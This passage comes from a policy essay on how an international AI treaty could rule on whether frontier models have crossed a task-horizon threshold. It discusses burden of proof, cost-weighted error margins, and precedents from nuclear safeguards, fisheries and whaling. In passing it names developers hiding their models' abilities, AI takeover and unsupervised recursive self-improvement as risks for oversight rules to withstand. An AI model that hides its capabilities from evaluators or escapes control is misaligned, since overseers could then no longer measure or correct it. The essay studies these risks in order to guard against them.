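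The International Court of Justice considered who bears the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Argentina had sued Uruguay over a mill on the river that forms their border. It argued that their 1975 treaty on the river took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. The court held that a party that asserts a fact must prove it. It said a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty but did not amount to "a reversal of the burden of proof". The court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify, but that Argentina had not proved a breach of the duties to prevent pollution.

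If the same approach applied to a horizon agreement that did not assign the burden of proof, a state alleging a crossing would have to prove it. That would mean the lower-bound rule, or at best the point-estimate rule, even if the preamble called for precaution. But the court was filling a gap in a treaty, and states can still agree on a different burden, as some have. The 1996 London Protocol on dumping at sea prohibits dumping anything not on a short list of materials, and even those need a permit. In 1989 the UN General Assembly recommended a moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas, with an exception for regions where statistically sound analysis supported effective conservation measures. The recommendation was not binding, but it put the statistical burden on those who wanted to fish.

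In 1995, Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued for reversing the burden of proof when he dissented from the International Court of Justice's refusal to reopen New Zealand's case against French nuclear testing. He wrote that a state that fears irreversible damage may be unable to prove the danger, because the state threatening the damage holds most of the necessary information. An outside evaluator of unreleased AI models is in much the same position.

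Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, since doing nothing carries risks too. A halt on frontier training could delay medical research, for example, and its supporters can't prove that it won't. The objection is sound against a general duty to avoid unproven harm, but weaker against a treaty whose parties have already decided which event they want to prevent and at what value of T.

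Courts also have a milder remedy than reversing the burden. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the same court allowed a state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when its opponent had exclusive control of the territory where the events took place. In *Pulp Mills*, the court added that the defending state should cooperate by providing the evidence it holds. A ruling body could combine these ideas by requiring developers to hand over their internal results and assuming the worst about anything they withhold. The burden of persuasion would stay with the body, but a developer could no longer win by withholding evidence. States that object to presuming guilt might accept this arrangement.

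### Crossed, not crossed or undetermined

Both presumptions require a yes or no, even when the evidence supports neither. The body could instead use both bounds and rule "crossed" if the whole interval is above T, "not crossed" if the whole interval is below T, and "undetermined" if T lies inside it. Testing laboratories already use graded verdicts. The 2019 guidelines from their international accreditation body include a scheme with "conditional pass" and "conditional fail" for results too close to the limit.

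For a threshold of 350 hours and an interval that extends a factor of two in each direction, the rule might look like this. The duties are suggestions.

| Estimated horizon | Ruling | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| below 175 h | not crossed | routine reporting |
| 175 to 700 h | undetermined | full access for evaluators, payment towards new test tasks, no training run larger than the last |
| above 700 h | crossed | halt |

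The middle row, "undetermined", would apply for a long time. A model exactly at the threshold has a 95% chance of receiving that ruling. If the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes 7.2 months to grow from 175 hours to 700, and it would stay in the middle zone for about 13 months if the interval were as wide as that of Opus 4.6. If T had been 16 hours, the body would have ruled "undetermined" on Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in turn. The duties attached to that ruling therefore matter at least as much as the halt.

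These precautions should be strict enough to slow the approach to T but mild enough for the body to impose without proof. The 2025 decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that developers will tolerate precautions without proof. A limit on the size of training runs would slow progress without stopping it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, a training run after 7.2 months can achieve as much as one almost twice its size could at the start.

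The middle ruling also needs a deadline, because without one a developer could continue under supervision indefinitely. A ninety-day deadline would let the frontier grow by a factor of about 1.8. The deadline should be counted from a developer's first undetermined model, and presenting a new model should not reset it. With releases as close together as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a deadline that reset with each model might never arrive.

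If the deadline passes without an answer, the body has to apply a default, which again raises the question of who has to prove the case. A default of continuing would let a developer simply wait for the deadline, while a default of halting would give it a strong reason to supply models, data and money before then. Halting seems the better default, with an exception for cases in which the developer did everything required and the body had no adequate test. In those cases the middle duties could continue for another fixed period. The exception is generous to developers, but without it they would have to halt because somebody else failed to build the tasks.

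### Lifting a halt

The groundwater guidance suggests reversing the burden of proof once a halt has begun. The body would have to prove that the model had crossed the threshold to start the halt, and the developer would have to prove that the model was below it to end the halt. This would keep the halt from stopping and restarting with every recalculation. But the analogy is limited in an important way, because a clean-up can remove the contamination, while nothing the developer does during a halt shortens the model's true horizon.

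A reversed burden of proof would make nearly every halt permanent, including halts that began by mistake. If the interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, a halt that began at an estimate of 2T would end only if the estimate fell by a factor of four, to T/2. The largest downward recalculation for Opus 4.6, which used only private tasks and adjusted for noisy human times, lowered METR's first published figure for its horizon by a factor of 2.7, too little to end such a halt.

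Separating two reasons for lifting a halt would be fairer. If somebody finds an error in the original calculation, such as the software fault that METR corrected in March 2026, the body should redo the calculation, and the halt should lapse if the corrected result would not have justified it under the original burden of proof. If the developer instead argues that the model did cross T but that training is now safe, the developer should have to prove that training is safe, because the horizon is no longer in dispute.

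In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies what such proof might consist of. Finke surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found that none specifies criteria for ending the agreement altogether. They mainly provide for a state that wants to leave early. For an agreement on AI, Finke compares several "relaxation conditions" for raising the limit in steps. Finke rates progress in preparedness, including safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of risk. A run of months without AI incidents is weak evidence that stronger models would be safe, and anyone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an incident.

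Finke was considering a limit on computation, and suggests that restrictions based directly on capability might not need conditions for relaxing them because they could capture the risk without a proxy. That seems doubtful for a task horizon, which measures what a model can do rather than whether people can control it. A halt at 350 hours would last forever unless the parties raised T. If they doubled it, developers could resume, and at the earlier pace they would reach the new threshold after 3.6 months of training and research.

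Finke's own recommendation puts the burden of proof on the supporters of a halt. The agreement would end after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the halt, and if the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke requires the parties' consent to keep the organisation from setting conditions that are too lax or too strict. That is a fair concern, but because the agreement expires, a state that wanted training to resume could refuse to agree to anything and wait. If the parties believe that training beyond T is dangerous until somebody shows otherwise, the halt should continue by default and the parties should vote on whether to lift it.

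Such a default may lead members to leave the agreement. Finke expects states to prefer treaties that they can leave if their assessment changes, and would let them withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. A government facing a halt whose grounds it could never disprove might use that clause. Four months is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, and slightly longer than the current doubling time of task horizons.

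## How many false alarms and missed crossings to accept

The parties still have to choose k, the margin in standard errors. The usual 1.96 is a statistical convention that doesn't account for the harm either error would do. If the parties can agree on how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm, they can calculate k instead.

### From costs to a margin

Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, C_M the cost of a missed crossing, and p the probability, given the evidence, that a model has crossed T. Declaring a crossing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Declaring nothing has an expected cost of p × C_M. A declaration is the cheaper choice when the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to

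p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the body should declare a crossing once it is more than 10% likely.

A confidence interval doesn't supply p by itself, because p also depends on which horizons the body considered plausible before the test. The simplest assumption is that it had no preference among doublings, so that a horizon between 100 and 200 hours was as likely as one between 200 and 400. Then p equals Φ(ln(ĥ/T)/s), and the cost rule becomes the general formula for the three rules, with

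k = Φ⁻¹( C_F / (C_F + C_M) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. The table gives the point estimate above which the body should declare a crossing, with hours for a T of 350. The third column assumes an interval of a factor of two each way, and the fourth an s as large as that of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Cost of a missed crossing, relative to a false alarm | Declare when p exceeds | Trigger if s = 0.354 | Trigger if s = 0.64 |
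|---|---|---|---|
| 39 times | 2.5% | 0.50T (175 h) | 0.29T (100 h) |
| 9 times | 10% | 0.64T (222 h) | 0.44T (154 h) |
| 3 times | 25% | 0.79T (276 h) | 0.65T (227 h) |
| equal | 50% | T (350 h) | T (350 h) |
| one third | 75% | 1.27T (444 h) | 1.54T (539 h) |
| one ninth | 90% | 1.57T (551 h) | 2.27T (795 h) |
| one 39th | 97.5% | 2T (700 h) | 3.5T (1,227 h) |

The point-estimate rule is the best choice if a false alarm and a missed crossing are equally bad. The lower-bound rule is best only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed crossing, and the upper-bound rule only if a missed crossing is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who proposes either bound should be able to justify that ratio. A government that thinks a missed crossing is three times as bad as a false alarm should want a declaration at 276 hours, which is closer to the point-estimate rule than to the upper-bound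 rule.

The value of p also depends on the assumption about doublings. If the developer's previous model had a horizon near 100 hours, an estimate of 300 hours is more likely to be too high than too low, and p is smaller than in the table.

### When a missed crossing is a delay

The formula treats each error as a single event that does a fixed amount of harm. In practice, a body that misses a crossing will usually catch it when it tests a later model, so the harm depends on how long that takes. The harm from a false alarm near T also depends partly on timing, because the agreement would have halted training anyway once the frontier reached T.

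The same formula works for delays. Suppose that each month of training beyond T causes harm c_M, and each month of permitted training lost to an early halt causes harm c_F. Waiting one more month causes harm c_M with probability p and avoids harm c_F with probability 1 − p, so the body should stop waiting when p exceeds c_F / (c_F + c_M). The parties then only have to compare the harm of halting a month too late with the harm of halting a month too early, which may be easier than estimating the harm of a catastrophe.

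Each month of being late probably does more harm than the last, however, because the models keep improving. Suppose the harm grows in proportion to the horizon, so that a month late at 2T is twice as bad as a month late at T, and that at T a month late is as bad as a month early. The trigger is then T × e^(−s²/2), which is 0.94T when s is 0.354 and 0.81T when s is 0.64. Parties who consider the two errors equally bad at the threshold therefore still have a reason to act slightly early, especially when the measurement is less precise.

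Faster progress makes each month of delay more serious. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier grows by 21% in a month, compared with about 11% at the pace of 2019 to 2025. A longer halt makes both early and late declarations more serious. If the halt lasts for years, an early declaration deprives people of the models between the declared horizon and T for all those years, not only for the months developers would have needed to build them. A late declaration leaves developers with models beyond T for just as long.

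Some researchers who propose slowing AI already measure the effect in time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more durable regime. If nobody would use the extra months, c_M is smaller than the danger alone suggests.

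### What each error would cost

People who would tolerate false alarms usually argue that governments can reverse a halt but not a catastrophe. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainty about alignment, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that if opponents of restraint admit humanity's survival might require it, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those cases.

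That is a good argument for being able to halt, but it doesn't give a value for C_M. C_M is the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a late ruling causes one. If a ruling one doubling late added a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, C_M would be a thousandth of that harm. Two governments that agree on how bad human extinction would be could still disagree about C_M by a factor of a hundred, because they disagree about that chance.

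With an s of 0.354, treating a missed crossing as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm lowers the trigger to 117 hours, and treating it as a million times as bad lowers the trigger only to 65 hours, because a normal distribution assigns almost no probability to very large errors. But nobody has checked whether horizon estimates follow a normal distribution nearly five standard errors from the centre, and the errors in METR's human times and fitted curves suggest that they may not. Parties who consider the danger that grave would do better to agree on a lower T than to rely on the tail of the distribution.

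Westover and Sheffield prefer false positives, but their decision is milder than a halt, since counting harmless work against a computing cap doesn't stop a company. Even so, they exclude some work from the count, though they point out that counting all of a company's work would be simple and hard to evade. They do this so that companies can spend their remaining computing power on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. A halt that began too early could sacrifice both benefits.

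An early halt may also use up a limited opportunity to pause. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that pauses do not give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it, and recommends restrictions that change as models improve. If governments would sustain a halt for only two years, a false alarm at T/2 would use those years on models that are less informative about the danger. Leicht (2026) similarly calls it a blunder in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* to halt AI progress and later resume it in a worse position. Leicht prefers to control the speed of development, partly because institutions need time to adjust.

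People disagree about how much a slowdown would set a country back relative to its rivals. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States would lose little or no speed overall, because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. Parrack also considers how this could fail, for example if China pooled its computing power and American companies couldn't, or if export controls broke down. The argument concerns one country slowing down by choice. Under a treaty, rivals would have to stop as well, and the harm from a false alarm would depend on whether they did.

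The risk that members will leave the agreement limits how cautious the body can be. A government that halts its companies over a model it believes to be below T has a strong reason to leave, and once enough members have left, nobody rules on the next model. Suppose one false alarm in ten would break up the agreement, and a broken agreement always led to a missed crossing. C_F would then be at least a tenth of C_M, however bad a missed crossing is, and the body shouldn't declare a crossing that is less than about 9% likely. With an s of 0.354, the trigger should then be no lower than about 220 hours. A false alarm can also weaken the body without breaking up the agreement. With a 16-hour threshold, the upper-bound rule would have forced the body to withdraw its declaration on Opus 4.5, which would have made the next declaration harder to enforce.

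### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how uncertainty about a threshold affects people's willingness to cooperate. Groups of ten students played a game for money in which each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group's total. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. In one version the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, while in another they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

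Nearly all groups reached the threshold when the players knew what it was, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't, and most groups failed to collect even 100 chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss barely reduced cooperation. When the threshold was uncertain, players also pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged.

The payoffs explain the collapse. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the group has exactly 150, a player who withholds one chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, withholding one raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That costs the player 15 cents on average, plus the 5 cents the chip would have earned, so withholding it is profitable for the player, even though the group as a whole loses €2 for every €1 saved.

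Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Their theory predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain width and fail above it, and the players behaved as predicted. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, that width is about 16 chips, at which withholding a €1 chip costs a player about €1 on average. The players would therefore need to know the threshold to within about 5% in either direction.

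Nobody can locate to within 5% the horizon at which AI becomes dangerous, or even agree on the odds of different values. In that respect the governments are worse off than the students, and similar experiments found that cooperation suffers particularly when players don't know the odds. A government might reasonably doubt that halting at 350 hours is any safer than halting at 400, just as a player doubts that one more chip will make a difference. A definite T gives the parties a shared target, but unlike the threshold in the game, it causes no loss when somebody passes it, so any loss has to come from the agreement's penalties.

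Barrett and Dannenberg did not vary measurement error, the uncertainty a ruling body faces. Their players could count the chips exactly, but parties to a horizon agreement would know T without knowing how close they were to it. Measurement error may still have a comparable effect on incentives. Under the point-estimate rule, lengthening a model's horizon by 10% from T raises the chance of a declaration by about 11 percentage points if s is 0.354, but by only about 6 if s is 0.64. However, the students could not punish anyone and played for small sums, so the experiments are better evidence about voluntary restraint than about an enforced halt. They support precise measurement and a clear threshold, but do not help in choosing k.

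### Tolerances in nuclear safeguards and fisheries

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false-alarm probability, the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when nobody has diverted any. It lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common verification levels for detecting a real diversion. The glossary has no legal status, so these are working values, not treaty commitments.

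The detection level determines how much work the inspectors do. If a store has N containers and a state would have to empty D of them to obtain enough material for a bomb, the inspectors measure

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

containers, where β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. For plutonium, the agency counts 8 kilograms as enough. In a store of 100 containers with 1.6 kilograms each, a state would have to empty five. Inspectors would need to measure 37 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, 13 for a 50% chance and only five for a 20% chance.

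Measurement error matters more in plants that process plutonium in bulk, where the records never exactly match the measured stock. To have a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms, the IAEA needs a standard error of at most 8 / (2.33 + 1.28), or 2.2 kilograms. According to the IAEA's glossary, a state can hide a diversion in the discrepancy between records and stock if the measurements are poor enough.

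The same two rates would be very hard to achieve for a horizon. A 1% chance of a false alarm at T and a 90% chance of catching a model at 2T would require an s of 0.19. If the success curve is as shallow as Opus 4.6's, evaluators would need about 220 unrelated tasks with lengths near the threshold to reach that s. With the false-alarm rate kept at 1%, the chance of catching a model at 2T would fall to 36% if s were 0.354 and to 11% if s were 0.64.

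The agency can choose a 1% false-alarm rate even if it considers missed diversions much worse than false alarms, because diversions are rare and nearly all the alarms from a less strict test could be false. Suppose that one plant in a hundred had lost 8 kilograms and that the standard error was 2.2. The agency's two error rates would then minimize the expected harm if a missed diversion were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A ruling body couldn't justify a 1% rate by the rarity of crossings, because on the present trend the frontier will eventually pass any fixed threshold. The consequences also differ, since an alarm at a plutonium plant leads to an investigation, while a declared crossing would lead to a halt.

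Fisheries agreements tolerate more false alarms. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers stocks that cross national boundaries or live on the high seas, requires management strategies to keep the risk of exceeding limit reference points "very low" but gives no figure. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on fishing in the North Atlantic, considers a strategy precautionary if the spawning stock has no more than a 5% chance of falling below its limit in any year.

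The Council also sets a higher warning level as a guard band on the cautious side. This level is the limit multiplied by e^(1.645σ), where σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the stock estimate. With the default σ of 0.2, it is about 1.4 times the limit. For a horizon, where the danger lies above the limit, the equivalent trigger would be T × e^(−1.645s), or 196 hours for a T of 350 and an s of 0.354. Under the cost rule, 5% corresponds to treating a missed crossing as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. However, when a stock falls below the warning level, the Council typically advises a smaller catch, not an immediate closure of the fishery. Its 5% is therefore a better precedent for the duties of an "undetermined" ruling than for a halt.

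### How the whaling commission tested its rule

A ruling body would apply its rule repeatedly, to models that keep improving and with estimates that may be biased, so the error rate of a single test doesn't measure how well the rule would perform over several years. The International Whaling Commission faced a similar problem and tested candidate rules on simulated whale populations before adopting one.

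In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling. According to the whale scientists Hammond and Donovan, one stated reason was that existing methods could not calculate safe catch limits because of scientific uncertainty. The Commission's Scientific Committee spent eight years developing a method that accounted for this uncertainty. It had three agreed objectives: stable catch limits, an acceptable risk of depleting a stock below a chosen level, and the highest sustainable catch. These objectives conflict because larger catches carry more risk, so the scientists had to measure each candidate rule against all three.

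The scientists simulated whale populations whose true size they knew. Each simulation produced surveys with random errors, the candidate rule set a catch limit from the results, and simulated whalers took their catch. The population then grew or shrank, and the cycle repeated for 100 simulated years. The scientists ran many of these simulations under difficult conditions, such as surveys that overcounted the whales, whalers who reported only half their catch, and stocks that earlier whaling had already reduced to 30% of their original size.

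In 1991 the Committee chose a procedure that Justin Cooke had proposed. Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, set out how it works. The algorithm uses only past catches and survey estimates. It fits a simple population model with three unknowns: the stock's productivity μ, its present size as a share of its original size, D, and the bias of the surveys. If these were known exactly, the catch limit would be

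L = 3μ × (D − 0.54) × P

where P is the present population, and zero if D is 0.54 or less. For example, a stock of 10,000 whales at 74% of its original size, with a μ of 0.02, would have a limit of 120 whales a year. Because the unknowns are uncertain, the algorithm calculates a probability distribution for L and sets the actual limit at a fixed percentile of it, typically the 41st. If it gives a probability of more than 41% that the stock is at or below 54% of its original size, the limit is zero.

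A rule's stated percentage can be a poor guide to how cautious the rule is in practice. The whaling algorithm's 41% trigger does not mean that missing a depleted stock is only 1.4 times as bad as banning whaling needlessly, as the cost rule would imply, because the algorithm is designed to exaggerate uncertainty. It treats the standard error of every survey as four times its actual size. A percentile slightly below the middle of such a wide distribution can be as cautious as an extreme percentile of a narrower one. The Committee set the percentile by adjusting it until the median population in a standard simulation of a slow-breeding stock was 72% of its original size after 100 years.

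The Committee ran its simulations for only 100 years, partly because computers were slow, but slow-breeding populations often kept changing for another two centuries. When statisticians later tested a re-tuned version of the rule over 300 years, no stock died out in their main trials. In trials with sudden mass deaths, a few simulated populations came close to extinction whichever setting the statisticians used.

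The Commission accepted the procedure but did not put it into effect. The IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) states that nobody should change the specification without the Commission's express instruction. It also postpones the procedure until members have agreed on the rest of a wider scheme, including inspectors and observers. The Commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had substantially under-reported its catches of blue, humpback and right whales, among others. Members never completed the scheme, and the pause is still in force. Many governments opposed commercial whaling at any catch limit, so simulations could not settle the disagreement.

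Some countries use the algorithm anyway. Norway, which objected to the pause and is not bound by it, manages its minke whaling with the algorithm (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006, *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*). Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The *Report of a Panel Appointed to Review Research and Recommendations* (2024) found that limits of 56 sei whales and 154 Bryde's whales were in line with the procedure. But Japan tunes the algorithm so that the standard simulated stock ends at 60% of its original size, not 72%. Besides publishing a formula, the parties to a horizon agreement therefore have to fix the setting that determines how cautious the formula is and agree in advance on what a ruling will lead to.

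### The same test for a horizon rule

The parties to a horizon agreement could test its rules in a similar way before signing it. In each simulated history, the true frontier would grow at a chosen rate and developers would release models at intervals. Each model's estimated horizon would be its true horizon multiplied by an error. The simulation would apply the candidate rule to the estimates alone and record whether the first declaration was a false alarm and, if not, how many months late it was.

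A simplified version can be calculated by hand. It assumes that the frontier doubles every 3.6 months, a new model appears every three months, and s is 0.354. It also assumes that all the error is shared, so every estimate in a given history is wrong by the same factor. The table gives the results for four rules.

| Rule | Trigger if T is 350 hours | Histories with a false alarm | Average date of declaration |
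|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound rule | 175 h | 85% | 2.1 months before the frontier passes T |
| Cost rule, missed crossing nine times as costly | 222 h | 66% | 0.9 months before |
| Point-estimate rule | 350 h | 23% | 1.5 months after |
| Lower-bound rule | 700 h | 0.6% | 5.1 months after |

The point-estimate rule gives a false alarm in fewer than half the histories because the body must wait for a new model before acting. The second row might surprise a government that had agreed to a ratio of nine to one. In about two thirds of the histories, the body would halt training over a model still below T, although on average it would be less than a month early. Parties should see such figures before they commit to a ratio.

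They could also choose a false-alarm rate they would accept and set k to match. Limiting false alarms to 10% of histories would require a k of about 0.6, which puts the trigger at 433 hours. The average declaration would then come 2.6 months after the frontier passed T. These figures are correct only if the estimates are right on average. If the estimates were too high by as much as Barry's adjustment for noisy human times implies, and T meant real working time, the same rule would give a false alarm in 44% of histories.

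The parties should therefore test each rule under unfavourable conditions, as the whaling scientists did, and prefer a rule that performs acceptably in all of them to one that performs best in the standard case. These could include estimates that are too low, jumps of more than a factor of two between releases, developers that hide their models' abilities, and faster growth. If horizons doubled every two months, for example, the lower-bound rule would lead to a declaration sooner, on average 3.5 months after the frontier passed T instead of 5.1, but the frontier would have reached about 3.4T by then instead of 2.7T.

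The candidate rules should also include gradual ones. The whaling algorithm lowers the catch limit as a stock approaches the protected level, so a small survey error changes the limit only slightly. A horizon agreement could shrink the largest permitted training run as the probability of a crossing rises. A single mistaken estimate would then do less harm than under an all-or-nothing halt.

A simulation of AI progress would be less reliable than one of whale populations, because biologists have observed how those populations grow, but nobody has yet seen how AI progress responds to an international limit. Regulators using the whaling algorithm also have decades to correct an early mistake with new surveys. At the present pace, with a release every three months, a body ruling on AI would see only two or three models while the frontier moved from T/2 to 2T.

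## Combining evidence from successive models

A ruling body would test two or three models while the frontier moved from T/2 to 2T. It may have to decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, or whether the frontier has, meaning that at least one model somewhere has a true horizon above T. Suppose five models each have a 30% chance of being above T. The body couldn't declare that any particular model had crossed, even on the balance of probabilities, but if the errors in the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one has crossed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five estimates contain the same error, so that either all the models have crossed or none has, that chance is 30%.

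The treaty should therefore state whether each duty depends on a particular model crossing the threshold or on any model crossing it. An order to one company to stop using a model should require evidence about that model. A halt that applies to every developer could reasonably begin once at least one model has crossed, even if nobody can tell which one.

The longest published horizon can understate the frontier because METR doesn't measure every release and developers use new models internally before releasing them. If a company does so for two months and horizons double every 3.6 months, its internal frontier would be about one and a half times the public one. Even with access to internal evidence, the frontier can be hard to determine. After investigating Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations.

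### The trend and its crossing date

The usual way to combine models is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

ln h = a + b × date

METR does this in two steps, as Moss explains in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. It fits a success curve for each model, then fits the line through the resulting horizons and the models' release dates. The doubling time is ln 2 / b, which comes to about four months on the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The line reaches the threshold at

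crossing date = (ln T − a) / b

With the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, b is 0.193 per month, so a frontier at 40 hours is 11.3 months from 350.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor adds a constant to every logarithm, so it changes a but not b. This is why the doubling times in the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler changed less than the horizons did. In this example, a 10% change in the doubling time shifts the crossing date by about 1.1 months, and no variation in that reanalysis changed the doubling time by that much. The reanalysis's factor of 2.3 in the level of the horizons shifts the date by 4.3 months. If T is a score on the same suite, the error in the level also affects T, so the date doesn't move.

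ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger human testers, and asks METR for the data to test this. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks. The estimated horizons of the best models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the fitted one.

A precise estimate of the past doubling time is also weak evidence of the curve's future shape. Moss fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data. They fit about equally well and had nearly identical calibration, but gave very different forecasts. Even a modest bend would change the forecast date. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the frontier would reach 350 hours in nine months instead of the 11.3 expected with a constant doubling time.

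Forecasters who work with these trends have had to revise their forecasts by large amounts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and the 80th percentile was 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by November the longest horizon was about a working week. After METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

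A ruling based only on the crossing date would also halt companies because of a forecast about models nobody had tested. The date is more useful for planning, since the body can use it to decide when to have long tasks ready and when to start testing every release.

Nguyen and Fithian's main statistical model pools results differently. It gives each task a difficulty that is the same for all AI systems, so older systems' failures help show which tasks are unexpectedly hard for their length. It also gives each system an ability score that doesn't involve human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's published horizons, and were closer to them than the model's own horizons were. The straight-line trend may therefore reflect general ability more than task length, which is acceptable for a growth rate but awkward for a treaty that specifies hours.

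Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combine results from whole benchmarks. A single benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a very bad one if both score zero, and it can't rank models that all score near its maximum. Their method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and links easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both. Epoch AI, a research group, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index has no natural unit, so a body would need a conversion before it could compare a score with 350 hours. Kinniment and colleagues accompany their November horizons with robustness checks and a separate modelling method called MCI. A treaty that used any combined measure would have to specify its components in advance, as it would for a task suite.

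### Errors that all the models share

Averaging several models helps less than it seems to, because METR tests them on the same tasks with the same human times. Let r be the correlation between the errors for any two models. Once the growth between releases has been subtracted, the average of n estimates has a variance of

s² × ( r + (1 − r)/n )

Averaging estimates from n models shrinks only the part of the error peculiar to each model. The shared part, a fraction r of a single model's error variance, stays the same however many models there are. With an illustrative r of 0.7, averaging five models cuts the standard error by 13%, compared with 55% if the errors were independent. An unlimited number of models would cut it by only 16%. An interval of a factor of two each way would narrow to a factor of about 1.8 with either five models or an unlimited number.

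Evaluators can estimate part of r from their own data by resampling the task families once for all the models together, refitting every curve, and measuring how strongly the models' horizons correlate across resamples. r should be high for models with similar horizons, because the same few long tasks determine their estimates, and lower for an old model and a new one, whose estimates depend on different tasks. Resampling can't reveal a bias in the human times, which affects every model.

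The same correlation makes comparisons between models more accurate, since a shared error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. Suppose a body tests five models released three months apart over one year, with an s of 0.354 and a true doubling time of 3.6 months. The 95% interval for the doubling time would run from 2.6 to 5.8 months if the errors were independent, and from 3.0 to 4.5 months with an r of 0.7. Testing on a common suite is therefore a good way to measure growth, although the shared error makes it a poor way to confirm that the horizon has reached a given level.

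The gap between benchmarks and real work may be the largest shared error. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted scores on the Epoch index into METR-style 80% horizons and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison uses converted scores at the 80% level, where METR's method is weakest, so it doesn't directly test the 50% horizon. But testing more models on the same tasks would not reveal such a gap. If the gap were constant, the doubling time would still be right, but Naam argues that it is widening, which would make the trend too steep for real work as well.

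Other benchmarks don't necessarily provide an independent check. A critic of METR's chart, writing for the AI news site Transformer, objects that benchmarks with similar trends often use guessed human times, have similarly unrealistic tasks, and are targets that leading companies train for. All three problems would bias the results in the same direction.

Shared error also weakens the popular safeguard of waiting for two results in a row. Under the point-estimate rule, a model exactly at T has a 50% chance of a false declaration. Requiring the estimates for two successive models at T to exceed it would lower that chance to 25% if their errors were independent, but only to 37% if the errors had a correlation (r) of 0.7. Under the lower-bound rule, the chance that two models at T both trigger a declaration is about 0.8% with the same correlation, compared with 0.06% if the errors were independent.

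Waiting for the next model also delays confirmation while the frontier horizon keeps growing. If a new model arrives every three months, the horizon grows by a factor of nearly 1.8 before the body can confirm the first result. A developer could lengthen the wait by submitting a weaker model in between, unless the rule counts only models that were at the frontier. Retesting the first model on a separately built set of private tasks would be better. This takes weeks instead of months if the tasks already exist, and most of the sampling error is independent of the error in the first test. A bias in how humans were timed could still affect both sets.

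### When a model jumps above the trend

A body could also use the trend to steady a noisy measurement. Suppose the trend predicts 8 hours for a new model, with a log spread of 0.405, meaning that models usually land within a factor of about 1.5 of the line. Evaluators then measure 16 hours, with an s of 0.476. The standard method weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the measurement gets a weight of

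0.405² / (0.405² + 0.476²) = 0.42

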